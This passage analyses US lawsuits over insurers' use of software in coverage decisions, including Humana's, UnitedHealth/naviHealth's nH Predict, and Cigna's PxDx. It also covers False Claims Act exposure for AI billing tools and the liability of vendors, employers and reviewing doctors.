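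People who challenge a Medicare coverage decision must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue. The members hadn't, and they argued that the process was useless. One of them, Sharon Merkley, alleges that she won appeal after appeal and that Humana issued a new denial each time, seven of them within 30 days. The members also allege that Humana usually pays the few claims that reach a federal administrative judge, so that no case reaches a court. If that's true, nobody could finish the process, and the court waived the requirement. The Minnesota court also waived it for UnitedHealth's patients, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025).

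Humana's best argument is that Medicare already regulates how plans make coverage decisions and whether their documents mislead members. The court answered that CMS would never review Humana's conduct, because no member would complete the appeals process. That answer is the weakest part of the opinion, since CMS can audit and punish a plan without waiting for an appeal.

The court dismissed a claim under North Carolina's unfair competition law because Medicare regulates how insurers make decisions, but it let a contract claim about the same conduct go ahead. That is a fine distinction, and a higher court might not accept it. The federal appeals court for the western states took a broader view of Medicare preemption in an earlier case, *Uhm v. Humana* (2010).

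Even if the distinction holds, insurers can avoid future contract claims by changing their documents. Once a plan tells members that software helps make its decisions, using the software doesn't break a promise to them. The 2024 federal rule would still apply, but members can't sue for damages under it.

The case is moving slowly. In May 2026, Humana expected to finish handing over its first set of documents by the end of the month, according to the court's *Order* (2026).

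### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The California case began in July 2023 and involves employer plans, so ERISA applies instead of the Medicare Act. Under ERISA, a company that decides claims for a plan is a fiduciary and must follow the plan's terms and act in the members' interest. Six patients alleged that Cigna breached this duty by using PxDx to do a medical director's job.

Three of the six couldn't pursue that claim. A Cigna medical officer, Julie Kessel, swore that Cigna sends a special letter whenever PxDx leads to a denial, and that it had sent none to these three. The patients believed that Cigna often conceals the program's role but had no evidence, so the judge found that PxDx hadn't handled their insurance claims. A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, got a letter in 2018 that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what the program did only from ProPublica's reporting in 2023. The judge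 ruled that the letter had given him enough notice, so he had brought two of his three legal claims too late.

Under these rulings, patients without a denial letter can't easily show that software decided their claims, and those who have one may reach the time limit before they understand what the letter means. A state law requiring insurers to explain in each denial letter what the software did would help more than a general notice on a website.

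The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had quoted Cigna's medical policy, which guides its staff, but not the terms of their plans that entitled them to the care. He gave them a chance to correct this.

Two claims went ahead. On the ERISA claim, the patients can ask for an order that makes Cigna change how it handles insurance claims, but the judge didn't decide whether they could also get money. In the other claim, the patients allege that Cigna competed unfairly by breaking California's clinician rule. Cigna argued that ERISA overrides that rule, but the judge held that the rule falls under ERISA's exception for insurance laws. The rule stops Californians from buying a cheaper policy under which someone other than a clinician can refuse care, which changes the bargain between insurer and customer.

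Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The second denial may matter less than it seems, because the plans' promise and the clinician rule would apply equally to a paper checklist. The company has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In August 2026 the two sides asked to move the deadline for the patients' class certification brief to 29 October (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

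### Vendors, employers and reviewing doctors

Suing the company that made the software is hard because patients usually have no contract with it. naviHealth is a defendant in the Minnesota case, where it has the same parent company as the insurer. In the Kentucky case, members sued only Humana, although Humana also used naviHealth as a contractor.

The administration's framework would protect vendors further, because it says states shouldn't penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. This is reasonable if an insurer misuses a sound product, for instance by treating a planning estimate as a limit, but much less so if the vendor sold the product as a way to cut nursing stays and helped set the targets.

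ERISA requires employers to act in their workers' interest and to monitor the companies that run their health plans. An employer that never asks how its claims processor uses AI might therefore be breaking the law. A self-funded employer also has a conflict of interest, because it saves money whenever the processor wrongly denies a claim. But KFF reports that courts have rarely applied these ERISA duties to health plans, and workers who sued their employers over them haven't succeeded so far. An employer could protect itself and its workers by requiring independent audits in its contract with the processor.

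None of the three suits names a reviewing doctor as a defendant, though the Minnesota complaint allows up to 50 unnamed parties to be added. Patients would struggle to win a case against the insurer's doctor, who never treated them, and the Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that ERISA blocks state negligence suits over coverage decisions by employer plans. A state medical board may be a bigger threat to the doctor. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court let the board investigate an insurer's medical director for refusing to approve surgery, because the court considered this a medical decision. A doctor who signs thousands of denials without opening a file could risk losing their licence, at least in states that take the same view.

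### When a hospital's AI produces false bills

The False Claims Act applies to hospitals that knowingly bill the federal government for something false. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a hospital can't protect itself by refusing to check its software. An honest mistake doesn't violate the Act, but a hospital that discovers an overpayment from Medicare or Medicaid must generally return it within 60 days.

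In the case of the mother whose diluted blood sample led a program to add a false diagnosis of anaemia, the hospital owes a refund at most if Medicaid paid for the birth and nobody noticed the mistake. But if an internal audit finds that the charts don't support most of the program's anaemia codes, and managers leave it running because revenue is up, every later claim with such a code could break the law.

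Under the False Claims Act, a violator owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine of at least about $14,000 (in 2025) for each false claim. If a hospital's coding program put a false code on 1,000 claims and each code added $3,000 to the bill, the hospital would owe $9 million for the losses and at least $14 million in fines. Employees can file these cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a coder who had warned managers about the program would have a strong reason to sue.

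A vendor can also be liable if it causes someone else to submit false claims. In December 2024 the Justice Department announced that Independent Health, an insurer in New York State, would pay up to $98 million to settle allegations that it had submitted diagnoses to Medicare that patients' records didn't support. Its subsidiary DxID had searched the records for extra diagnoses, and DxID's former chief executive agreed to pay $2 million herself. The settlement included no finding of liability, but a company that sells AI for this work should expect the same scrutiny.

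The Act does not cover most of the disputed money in the Blue Cross Blue Shield studies, because those figures concern private insurance. Private insurers can audit the claims, demand repayment under their contracts or sue for fraud. California and Illinois also let whistleblowers sue over fraud against private insurers. None of these remedies helps when a code is accurate but the payment for it is too high; in that case, the insurer needs a new contract.

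### Whether relying on a vendor's tool is a defence

Insurers can fairly compare a prediction to a published guideline. When a doctor consults a guideline and then denies a claim, the decision is the doctor's, not the publisher's. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum makes this argument about nH Predict, which it calls a care-support tool. UnitedHealth should win on this point if the documents show that reviewers often departed from the forecast when a patient's chart gave them reason to.

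Patients can reply that the insurer made the promise. It chose the tool, decided how much weight staff should give it and kept the savings. Patients can't inspect the software or pick a different vendor. If relying on the vendor excused the insurer, and having no contract with patients excused the vendor, nobody would be liable for the mistake. Medicare's rules support the patients, because a Medicare Advantage plan remains responsible for work it gives to a contractor.

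How well a company can defend itself by saying it trusted its software depends on whether liability requires knowledge. A breach of contract doesn't require bad intent, so an insurer that promised review by a physician and didn't provide it is liable even if it sincerely trusted the software. Fraud and violations of the False Claims Act do require some kind of knowledge. A hospital that tested a coding tool, checked samples of its output and corrected the errors it found has a good defence if it misses one, but each warning it ignores weakens that defence.

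An insurer that loses a lawsuit can try to recover the money from its vendor if their contract allows it. UnitedHealth would gain little from this because naviHealth belongs to the same group. Humana would have a much better reason to try, because it bought the service from naviHealth, which its largest competitor now owns.
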